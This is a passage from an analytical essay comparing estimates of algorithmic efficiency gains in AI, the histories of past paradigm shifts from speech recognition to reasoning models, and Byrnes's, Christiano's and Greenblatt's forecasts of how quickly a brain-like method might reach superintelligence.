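Byrnes tries to work out where the improvements came from. He describes himself as "not remotely an expert" and has never trained a language model, so his numbers are guesses.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's guess at the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer, tokenizer | Under 10 times since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
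| Long context | Smaller stores of keys and values | Very important, but no number |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Low-precision numbers, dividing work among chips | Perhaps 20 times over a hasty first version, or 3 times over one with months of work behind it |
| Data | Examples from experts, text written by stronger models | Important, but no overall number |
| Changes other than efficiency | RLVR, images, use of tools | No number |

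His guess for the core algorithm is a gain of at most 9 times, the product of 2 to 3 from mixture-of-experts designs, under 1.5 from five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 from tricks they did not test. He guessed 3 to 5 in the first version of his post and raised the figure after readers pointed out further innovations. The speedrun's rate of 1.6 times a year would give about 27 times over seven years. That is well above his limit of 9, although some of the gain comes from tricks that work only on small models or suit only this contest.

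Byrnes also leaves the two largest known gains, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data, out of this figure. He can reasonably treat the transformer as a new paradigm. He classes the Chinchilla correction as fixing a hyperparameter mistake, but a field that quickly gets close to its ceiling shouldn't go two years without correcting such a mistake, especially at the height of its interest in scaling. He replies that the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it took a series of expensive runs. That explains the delay, but a new paradigm that needs large runs could have the same problem.

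He finds long context the hardest category to judge. Multi-query attention made long texts practical but lowered quality somewhat, and later designs recovered most of the loss. Such a gain is difficult to express as a multiple of compute because it makes a previously impractical task possible.

Gains from hardware-specific work are limited because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a stored number cannot take up less than one bit. FlashAttention sped up some training setups about threefold, but nobody can repeat that gain every year. One commenter on Byrnes's post listed the utilization of several large training runs as 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022, and 38–55% in 2024. Engineers have worked hard to keep utilization from falling as clusters grew, so it has changed little overall.

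Data improvements are easier to continue, because a stronger model can produce better examples for the next small one. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, called the teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute for the teacher.

Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the fall in the price of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year for open models (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that the large models being distilled keep improving, so a small model of fixed size does too. His answer seems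 right, but it means progress in small models depends on someone continuing to train better large ones.

### The nanochat check

To test his accounting, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score therefore fell roughly 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

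Byrnes suggests that it could break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithm) × 2.5 (hardware-specific optimisation) × 8 (better data) = 600

Device speeds and hourly prices support the hardware factor. A TPU v3 device could do about 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second for $8 an hour. An H100 does about 10^15 for the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid, or about 6.3 times as many operations per dollar.

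The remaining factor is about 95, and the total cost doesn't determine how to divide it. Byrnes chose 5, 2.5 and 8 to make the product fit. If better data had contributed only a factor of 3, the core algorithm would have to contribute about 13, which is more than he allows for all the years since 2018. The check therefore shows that his explanation is possible, but gives little reason to prefer it to one with much more algorithmic progress.

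The data factor of 8 is plausible if it includes learning how to use data well, but probably too high for better text alone. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used a carefully filtered collection of educational text. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites earlier replications in which this newer text reduced the tokens needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 3 to 4 for the largest version and about 10 for the smallest. But OpenAI had probably repeated its text many times and chosen a poor balance of model size and data, and the post estimates the gain from text quality alone at 2 to 4 times. The choice of model size and number of passes over the text is part of the training recipe, and researchers would have to work it out again for a new method.

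By 4 March 2026, contributors had cut nanochat's training time to 2.02 hours, a third less than in January. The largest single saving came from switching to a different text collection.

### Higher estimates and other replies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was multiplying efficiency by about 4 each year. He described a stream of improvements, most of them small (about 1.2x), some about 2x, and a few about 10x. Byrnes read this as a claim of at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he could not reconcile with his own accounting. A commenter pointed out that Amodei had given only the current rate. Progress could have been slower in earlier years, when far fewer people worked on it.

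Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. This makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive, but multiplying that gain by the growth in chips overstates the total, since utilization has only returned to where it started. The argument is sound, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Amodei's figure contains this error. Amodei also has access to unpublished results that Byrnes lacks.

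Other commenters argued that Byrnes had left out too much. One listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of that team replied that their study covered only the period up to 2023. The commenter who listed the techniques also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a sentence-completion test with about a tenth of the compute, and that no published algorithm obviously explained the difference. Byrnes pointed to Gopher's much larger collection of books. Whatever the cause, other developers had not reached the same efficiency two years later, which counts against the view that a field quickly approaches the limit of its efficiency.

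Whether RLVR counts as an efficiency gain matters most for the total. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an August 2025 analysis which found that reasoning models, which developers train largely with RLVR, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Ho's newsletter puts the gain at roughly 10 times on tests of science and mathematics. If RLVR counts as an improvement to language models, the field found one of its largest gains about seven years after the transformer. If it counts as a new paradigm, the first school's claim holds, but only because that definition excludes the largest exceptions to it.

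### The first years of a new method

Suppose a method first works well with 10^26 FLOP. If the first school is right, and better software and settings could cut the compute needed by a hasty early version by a factor of 20, developers might find most of this gain in a year. The requirement would fall to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then change little. If the second school is right, and the requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, as it has for language models, reaching that level would take about three years. After ten years, the method would need only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a small team could afford.

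Both patterns appear in other fields. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Much of that drop came from cheaper computing and better use of the chips, and gains of those kinds run out. They also cite software for a class of planning and scheduling problems, which doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a total speedup of more than 500,000 times. The head of a company that sells such software made that measurement, so he had an interest in reporting a large gain.

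For a new architecture or training signal, a mixture of quick and slow gains seems most likely. Its developers should gain a lot in the first year or two from fixing poor settings and slow code, because they can borrow tools and experience from the established method. In language models, the slower gains came from better data, RLVR, and the right balance of model size and data, which depended on larger runs or on ideas nobody had yet tried seriously. Byrnes expects his brain-like paradigm to have fewer slow gains, because it would not depend on training data and small experiments would be quick. Both reasons depend on his picture of that paradigm being right.

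If the slow gains depend on growing compute, they may stop when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. But it also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found other improvements.

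The fastest rates in the table are the least relevant to the first developer of a new method. A company that is catching up can copy published techniques and train on a stronger model's answers, and it already knows that the result is possible. The first developer has no stronger model of the same kind to learn from. MIRI's 16 to 60 times a year is therefore a better guide to how soon others could follow than to how fast the first developer would improve.

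## How past transitions went

At least five transitions are recent enough to date fairly closely. Neural networks took over speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation. The transformer then replaced the LSTM in language modelling, and RLVR produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each history below covers when somebody first stated the idea, when it first matched the established method, when companies deployed it widely, what was missing in between, and what it reused.

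The five transitions differ in how much they changed. In speech, vision and translation, neural networks replaced simpler statistical models or hand-designed features. The transformer changed the architecture, and RLVR changed the training signal. None of the five introduced a new learning principle of the kind Byrnes expects, because they all used neural networks trained by backpropagation.

### Speech recognition

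The established speech recognition method combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly the beginnings, middles and ends of sounds. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) estimates how well each state fits a short slice of the recording. *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) describes the GMM as the industry standard for 30 years.

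Neural networks are almost as old in speech recognition. Bourlard (2018), in *Evolution of Neural Network Architectures for Speech Recognition*, traces them to the mid-1980s. The usual design, which Bourlard and Morgan describe in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, keeps the HMM but replaces the GMM with a neural network. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, dates the first proofs of concept to the late 1980s and calls what followed a "20-year dry-spell".

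Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain that neural networks stalled in speech recognition because the hardware and training methods of the time couldn't handle many layers and a lot of data, and networks with one hidden layer weren't good enough to seriously challenge Gaussian mixture models (GMMs). GMMs were also improving. Dong Yu of Microsoft, interviewed for Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, says that neural networks fell behind on large vocabularies after the invention of discriminative training, which refines a GMM system to make it more accurate.

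In 2009, deep networks began to do well on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences that researchers use to test new methods. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton reported in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* that their network got 23.0% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. They first trained the layers one at a time, without labels, to model their input, and then trained the whole network to identify sounds. On a GPU, one pass through the data took about 5 minutes in the first stage and 13 in the second.

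The network's input was a set of sound features that suited GMMs. Hinton and colleagues report that using less processed features lowered the deep network's error rate from 22.4% to 20.7%. The best GMM system in their comparison reached 21.7%, so the network outperformed it only with the less processed features.

Large vocabularies also required a change in what the network predicted. The TIMIT network predicted the states of single sounds, while good GMM systems used states that also depended on the neighbouring sounds. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, trained a deep network to predict these finer states. Its sentence accuracy on voice searches was 9.2 percentage points higher than that of a GMM system with basic training, but only 5.8 points higher than that of one with discriminative training.

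A larger experiment used 309 hours of telephone conversations and added the improvements one at a time:

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| GMM with discriminative training | 27.4% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| Same network, also given five slices of sound on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers and a similar number of weights | 19.6% |
| Same, with more accurate training labels | 18.6% |
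| GMM with 2,000 hours of data and adaptation to each speaker | 18.6% |

Even the network with one hidden layer beat the GMM trained on the same data once it could use the neighbouring slices. Layer-by-layer training, which had revived interest in deep networks, improved the result by less than a percentage point. Hinton and colleagues later attributed most of the gain to the neighbouring slices and the finer states, so the field had been wrong to give layer-by-layer training most of the credit.

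The new system reused the old one's HMM, language model, and software for finding the likeliest sentence. Its training labels came from a GMM system, which had matched each slice of sound to an HMM state. A more accurate GMM system produced a more accurate network, so decades of work on the old method directly helped its replacement.

The remaining engineering went quickly. At first, a network needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, too slow for a live service. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using fast processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds. In June 2012, Microsoft put deep networks into a service that indexes audio and video. In *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, Knies (2012) calls this the first release of deep networks in a commercial speech product and reports 10–20% fewer errors and about 30% less processing time than the best GMM systems.

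Google followed within two months, using deep networks for speech recognition on Android phones. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) had trained Google's network on 5,870 hours of voice searches, and its word error rate was 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for the GMM system. But Google's voicemail transcription had used GMMs since 2009, and Google announced the service's move to LSTMs only in 2015, according to *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015).

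Progress came mainly from better chips and a better training recipe. Vanhoucke also mentions larger collections of speech, but the neural network outperformed the GMM on telephone calls when both were trained on the same 309 hours of data.

### Convolutional networks in vision

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation to read handwritten postcode digits. The network had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation. When Karpathy rebuilt the network 33 years later in *Deep Neural Nets*, training took about 90 seconds on a laptop.

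Karpathy then updated the training recipe without making the network larger. A newer loss function and optimizer, training on altered copies of the images, dropout, and a different activation function together lowered the error rate from about 4.1% to 1.6%. With seven times as much data, it fell to 1.25%. So a better recipe would have helped a lot even on 1989 hardware, although a network of that size could never have recognised ordinary photographs.

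Convolutional networks soon worked well on digits. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues reported that a commercial system built on them was reading several million bank cheques a day. For photographs, the established method was to pass hand-designed features, such as descriptions of the edges around a point, to a simpler classifier. Convolutional networks could not yet compete with this method because there were too few labelled photographs and too little computing power.

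GPUs supplied the computing power. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used them to train convolutional networks that recognised 99.46% of the traffic signs in a contest, compared with 98.84% for people. The labelled photographs came from ImageNet, a dataset introduced in 2009 and first used in a contest in 2010.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, on 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. On data from the 2010 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 17.0% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the best published result from hand-designed features. In the 2012 contest, averaging the predictions of seven such networks gave an error rate of 15.3% by the same measure, compared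 with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Design and training choices also mattered. Krizhevsky and colleagues used an activation function that made a small test network learn about six times as fast, and their large network overfitted badly without dropout. But they also thought faster GPUs and larger datasets alone would improve their results. Data and chips were probably the main constraints, because the network's basic design had changed little since 1989.

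Google bought the three researchers' company and in 2013 used networks of this kind to let people search their own photographs. Google said it took the work from an academic laboratory to a public product in a little over six months. The new method reused the labelled photographs and the contest that the field had created while hand-designed features still performed best.

### Machine translation

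Phrase-based translation also faced a rival that was older than most people realised. In 1997, two Spanish groups separately trained recurrent networks to read a sentence in one language and produce its translation in another. Their design resembles that of later neural translation systems, but they could test it only on small artificial tasks, and hardly anyone took it up for the next sixteen years.

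In September 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained LSTMs to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and then into a French sentence. Five of these networks together scored 34.8 BLEU on a standard test. That beat a phrase-based baseline, which scored 33.3, but not the best system in that year's translation contest, which was also phrase-based and had scored 37.0.

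Recipe changes made a large difference here too. Reversing the order of the English words raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, because it put the beginning of the English sentence next to the beginning of the French one. In the same month, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation, so the network no longer had to encode a long sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers. A month later, Thang Luong and colleagues reached 37.5, beating the contest's best system. They used a word-alignment program from statistical translation to work out which source word each unknown word corresponded to, then looked up that source word in a dictionary.

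Google switched its Chinese-to-English service to neural translation in September 2016 and had extended it to eight languages by November. Its researchers had spent the previous two years on deeper networks with attention, a vocabulary of word fragments, and low-precision arithmetic to make the system fast enough. One test set took 1,322 seconds to translate on CPUs, 3,028 seconds on a GPU, and 384 seconds on Google's own TPUs. In human ratings, the new system made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system it replaced.

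For languages with a lot of translated text, neural translation improved through one new idea (attention), a better training recipe, and better chips for training and serving. Data was not the main obstacle for these languages, as phrase-based systems had already used the translated text.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

The transformer is the only one of the five that beat the established method in the paper that introduced it. In June 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google reported 28.4 BLEU for English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above any earlier system, after training the model for three and a half days on eight GPUs.

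The transformer was first tested on translation, and results in pure language modelling took another year. In June 2018, OpenAI released the first GPT, a transformer pre-trained on books. When its developers replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the average score on their language tasks fell by 5.6 points. That September, Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli at Facebook cut the perplexity on a large set of Wikipedia articles from 29.2, the best earlier result, to 18.7. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss per word fell from 3.37 to 2.93.

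The main thing missing before the transformer was the idea. GPUs, the text, the prediction task and the optimizer already existed, and translation models had used attention for three years. "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrence and kept most of the rest. The resulting transformer suited GPUs better than the LSTM did.

Google began using BERT, a transformer that it had pre-trained on text, in its search engine in October 2019, at first for about one in ten English searches in the United States. Its translation service moved more slowly, although Google had invented the transformer for translation in 2017. In June 2020, Google described a hybrid that processed the source sentence with a transformer but still generated the translation with a recurrent network. Most of the improvement in quality had come from using a transformer on the source sentence, and the recurrent network was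 much faster at generating text.

### Reasoning models

Researchers trained text generators with rewards computed by a program before reasoning models existed. In 2016, Google's translation researchers used reinforcement learning to train their system further, aiming to raise an automatic score similar to BLEU. This added about a point of BLEU for English to French, but human raters noticed no improvement. In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR. They had a model with 6 billion weights write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that ended in the right answer.

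OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company reported that the model solved 44.6% of the problems on the first attempt in the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The first published result was already a product that paying customers could use. OpenAI has not disclosed when it began the work, so we don't know how long it took, although we do know how long its competitors took.

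DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, about the same as the full version of o1. DeepSeek also trained a companion model, R1-Zero, by applying RLVR to its existing pre-trained model, V3-Base, without first giving it worked examples. RLVR alone raised the score from 15.6% to 71.0%. By April 2025, Anthropic and Google were also selling reasoning models, and OpenAI had released o3.

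This was fast partly because almost everything else was already in place. The model had learned a good deal of mathematics in pre-training and sometimes produced the right answer, as RLVR requires. The software for reinforcement learning came from earlier work with human judgements, and large collections of mathematics and programming problems with known answers already existed.

DeepSeek's experiments suggest that RLVR works much better on a strong pre-trained model than on a weaker one. A smaller model, with 32 billion weights, scored 47.0% on the contest after RLVR. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by R1, so it gained more from imitating the stronger model than from RLVR.

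The main thing missing was a training recipe that kept improving the model over long runs. A sufficiently capable pre-trained model was also necessary. It doesn't fit under data, chips, recipe or idea alone, because it is the product of all four.

It is debatable how widely companies had deployed reasoning models by early 2025. R1 was free from the day of its release, and OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a small reasoning model, o3-mini, at the end of January. But in August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that less than 1% of free users used reasoning models on a given day before GPT-5 came out, and 7% did afterwards.

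### Where the clock starts

| Transition | Early version | First result ahead of the established method | Wide deployment | What gave way | What it reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in speech | Late 1980s | 2009: 23.0% of sounds wrong, against 24.4% | August 2012, Android | Chips, recipe | HMM, search software, labels from the old system |
| Convolutional networks for photographs | 1989 | 2012: 15.3% error, against 26.2% | 2013, Google photo search | Data, chips | Labelled photographs, contest |
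| Neural translation | 1997 | October 2014: 37.5 BLEU, against 37.0 | Autumn 2016, Google Translate | Idea, recipe, chips | Translated text, alignment software |
| LSTM to transformer | 2014 (attention) | 2018: perplexity 18.7, against 29.2 | October 2019, Google Search | Idea | Attention, text, GPUs |
| Reasoning models | 2022 (STaR) | September 2024: 44.6% of problems solved, against 9.3% | January 2025, free versions | Recipe, once strong pre-trained models existed | Pre-trained models, software, problems with known answers |

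We can use these dates to count the years to wide deployment from either the early version or the version that eventually won. The winning versions were the deep networks of 2009, AlexNet, the translation systems of 2014, the transformer paper, and o1-preview.

| Transition | Years from the early version | Years from the version that won |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | about 23 | 3 |
| Vision | 24 | about 1 |
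| Translation | 19 | 2 |
| Transformer | 5 | 2 |
| Reasoning models | 3 | under 1 |

The same histories can be used to argue that new methods need decades of work, based on the first count, or that they take over almost at once, based on the second. The second count is more misleading for forecasting, because nobody can identify the winning version until it has won. In 1990, a researcher working on neural networks for speech had a method that looked promising and no way of knowing that it was two decades too early.

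Even the early dates are open to dispute. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, Schmidhuber (2022) traces a form of linear attention back to his own work in 1991, which would lengthen the transformer's wait from 5 years to 28. For reasoning models, the wait would be over 30 years if counted from the reinforcement learning algorithms of the early 1990s, or about 7.5 years if counted from the transformer in 2017, without which RLVR would not have worked as it did.

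The date of the first success can also change depending on which result is counted. In the comparison by Mohamed and colleagues, a recurrent neural network whose result Tony Robinson published in 1994 got 26.1% of the TIMIT sounds wrong, while a standard HMM system got 27.3% wrong. By this measure, neural networks first beat the established method in speech 15 years before the usual date, but this made little difference to what companies used.

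The years in the first count also represent very different amounts of work. Few people worked on neural translation between 1997 and 2013, so those sixteen years may have involved fewer person-years than the two years before Google's launch. A lag measured in calendar years includes both the time needed to solve a problem and the time when people ignored it. In speech and vision, waiting for faster chips was unavoidable to some extent, but Karpathy's experiment suggests that part of the delay in finding the recipe was avoidable.

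### The methods missing from the list

All five methods succeeded, which is why people have written their histories. The TIMIT comparison shows some of what such a list leaves out. Besides the deep network, it contains nine methods with error rates from 24.4% to 36%. Five of the nine had lower error rates than the standard HMM system's 27.3%. None of these five replaced GMMs in commercial products, although one was a variant of the HMM. New methods therefore often beat the established one on a small test but rarely replaced it.

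Even that comparison leaves out methods whose inventors never published a score. DeepSeek is an exception, because its R1 paper described two failed attempts. One rewarded each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, and the other searched through possible solutions using a method modelled on AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. Many researchers had considered both promising. They may still work with a better recipe, and capsule networks may still work on better hardware, but until they do, a table of lags can't include them.

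The lags of winners therefore cannot give the odds for a newcomer. Let s be the share of new methods that eventually succeed, and F(t) the share of those successes that happen within t years. If a method has not succeeded after t years, the chance that it ever will is

s · (1 − F(t)) / (s · (1 − F(t)) + 1 − s)

From histories of successful methods, we can learn something about how long success takes (F), but not what share of new methods succeed (s). Suppose half of all successful methods succeed within five years. If one new method in ten eventually succeeds, a method that has not succeeded after five years has about a 5% chance of doing so later. If the lags are the same but one in two eventually succeeds, the chance is about 33%.

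We can't learn much about F from five winners either. In the second count, all five took three years or less. If they were a random sample of successful transitions, we could say with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of such transitions are that fast, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. But they are neither a random sample nor independent. Google deployed the winner in four of the five cases, Hinton co-wrote the main papers in both speech and vision, and Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet and 2014 translation papers. AlexNet's success also made people more willing to try large neural networks on translation. Work on translation produced attention, which led to the transformer, and reasoning models are transformers. It may be more accurate to think of the five cases as stages of one long transition to large neural networks than as separate trials.

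The cases do support some weaker claims. Speech and vision show that a sound method can lose to its rivals for twenty years, so a long record of failure doesn't prove that a method is bad. Every winner reused data, software or trained models from earlier methods, and the stages with the most to reuse were generally quicker. This fits the speed of the reasoning models, where a close competitor followed the first developer after four months. That gap is therefore a poor precedent for a method that cannot start from a pre-trained transformer. A new learning principle with its own kind of data and software would have much less to reuse, and none of the five winners had to do without such reuse.

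## Forecasts of how much work the next paradigm will need

Forecasts about a new learning principle rely more on argument than on precedent. The boldest is in *Foom & Doom 1*, where Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like method does something impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. By superintelligence he means a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

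He counts the 30 person-years from the point when the method is clearly relevant to general intelligence, for example because it helps with AI research, opens up a large new market, or convinces many people that it is the way forward. Just before that point, he expects it to look like probabilistic programming does today, which wins on a few benchmarks, has some niche uses and enthusiasts, and otherwise attracts little interest. He thinks getting that far will take a lot of work, and that the whole process will probably take 5 to 25 years. His forecast is therefore compatible with the decades that neural networks spent in obscurity.

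### Byrnes's premises

Byrnes assumes that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. For example, he assumes they will never be able to write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He doesn't defend this assumption in the essay, and expects it to become clear quite soon whether he is right.

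He then argues that a fairly simple algorithm can do what language models can't. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for.

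If such an algorithm exists, we might expect somebody to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential, but he lists a few exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof could still turn out to be short.

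His low estimate of person-years follows mainly from his view of imitation. Copying human text gives language models useful abilities early, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities without copying people, as AlphaZero did, and whatever got it to human level should take it further. He thinks anything that could keep such a system from reaching superintelligence would also keep it from becoming impressive, because being impressive already requires language and intellectual work beyond what language models can do.

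After that point, he thinks developers could easily improve the system by giving it more neurons, running it faster, making it more curious, or copying it and merging what the copies learn. Slow progress would require an obstacle that takes hundreds of person-years to overcome but didn't prevent the impressive results, and he can't think of one. Researchers who got stuck could also draw on some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain, which he expects to become much more useful once somebody understands the general principle.

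The short calendar time also requires fast training. Byrnes expects a system to go from random connections to an adult human level in about two weeks, at least 100 times faster than a person. This estimate depends on his very low guess for compute, and on researchers having already made the algorithm efficient and parallel during the obscure stage. He argues that nobody would do a year-long training run if a few months of engineering could shorten it. At the low end of his range, a single training run passes both thresholds, perhaps in the same week.

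Byrnes contrasts his forecast with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, which by his account involves millions of person-years of research over the same gap. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. One million person-years in the same time would take half a million people, or AI systems doing as much work. Both forecasts still have the world changing within months, which Byrnes explains with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

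speed of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

AI 2027 predicts that improvement will be difficult and get harder, but that the research effort supplied by AIs will grow faster than the difficulty. Byrnes predicts that improvement will be easy enough for a small group to manage without the AI having to improve itself.

### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano made the main opposing argument in 2018. He argued that it is usually easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a worse version of general AI would still be extremely valuable. Somebody will therefore build and use the worse version first, and the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the full version exists. Christiano expects the period of rapid change, called the takeoff, to be slow.

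*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The article reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

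Christiano considered chimpanzees the best argument against his own view. Their brains are not so different from ours, yet they do no science, which suggests that a slightly incomplete general AI might be equally useless. He thought the comparison was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for science, whereas developers would be trying to make their incomplete system useful and would probably make it much more useful than a chimpanzee.

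By this argument, developers could use the easy improvements on Byrnes's list, such as speed and copying, before the system reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still lacks. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. If speed and copying are easy, something else must be slow, and people who expect gradual progress have to say what it is.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who estimated the compute of a human lifetime, identifies a part of development that would be slow. He expects the first systems that match top experts to be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Closing that gap would take a while, and in the meantime the systems, already better than people at some tasks, would do valuable work.

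If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, a 1,000-fold gap takes about seven years to close. At a tenfold yearly gain, it takes three. Closing it within Byrnes's upper limit of two years would require a gain of about 32-fold a year. Nearly every central estimate for language models is lower than that, and the few higher ones mostly measure how fast latecomers catch up. Byrnes argues, in a note added to his essay in July 2026, that a brain-like method would not go through the same long series of improvements. No one can check this yet, but it means that he and Greenblatt disagree more about how inefficient the first impressive system will be than about the speed of research.

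Greenblatt also doubts that a simple algorithm would be quick to perfect. He writes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's models took many years of research. He thinks the brain looks considerably more complex. Greenblatt considers it possible but unlikely that existing brain research will let researchers solve the remaining problems all at once, as Byrnes expects. Another reader adds that the part of the genome that codes for the brain may be only about a megabyte, but its small size doesn't mean anybody can read it.

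### Would half a brain be useful?

Much of the disagreement is about whether an unfinished brain-like system could do anything valuable. Greenblatt thinks developers would make it useful by adding imitation, even if the brain itself doesn't learn that way. They could pair it with a language model or change the algorithm so that it learns from human text, perhaps using 10^26 FLOP on the best data available. A weak version would then be useful early, which would make progress more gradual.

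Byrnes expects the addition to do harm. A person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model in training just becomes more likely to produce that remark in the same context. Byrnes thinks a person with such a reflex built in would learn less. He accepts that predicting what other people will say is useful, but distinguishes this from automatically saying it oneself. Greenblatt replies that the label doesn't matter, because if data from people improves the system by any route, the system will improve more smoothly through the human range.

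Go provides evidence for both of them. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, also learned without human games. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt, who gives these figures, warns that comparing points within one run can exaggerate the pace, and notes that the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. Earlier Go and chess programs, which had help from human games and rules of thumb, took many years to pass through the range of human skill. The first AlphaGo also began by imitating people, and the version that learned without human games came later. That order favours Greenblatt, because it suggests that developers will use human data when it gets them results sooner.

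Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, if the analogy held, language models would first automate a large part of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using enormous amounts of compute. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, and it seems to fit Greenblatt's forecast better than his own, which involves a small group with a few chips.

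Another commenter objects that evolution produces new designs in small steps, each of which normally has to help the animal that has it. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, most of them must have been useful before the rest existed. So researchers might find a few, build something impressive, and then take a long time to find the others.

Byrnes answers that the early innovations would not count as impressive, so his 30 person-years would not yet have begun. Another reader compares the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed that engine from simpler ones that all worked, but someone who copies it part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

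Both replies are reasonable, since an innovation that helps a mouse survive may be useless to a software company. But Byrnes's reply also makes his forecast easier to satisfy. As language models improve, a new method has to do more to count as impressive, so less work remains between that point and superintelligence. The forecast could come true mainly because the standard for "impressive" had risen. We would then learn little about the total amount of work, which somebody planning to build the method would want to know.

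### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt puts rough numbers on his view and warns that they aren't stable:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI | 3% |
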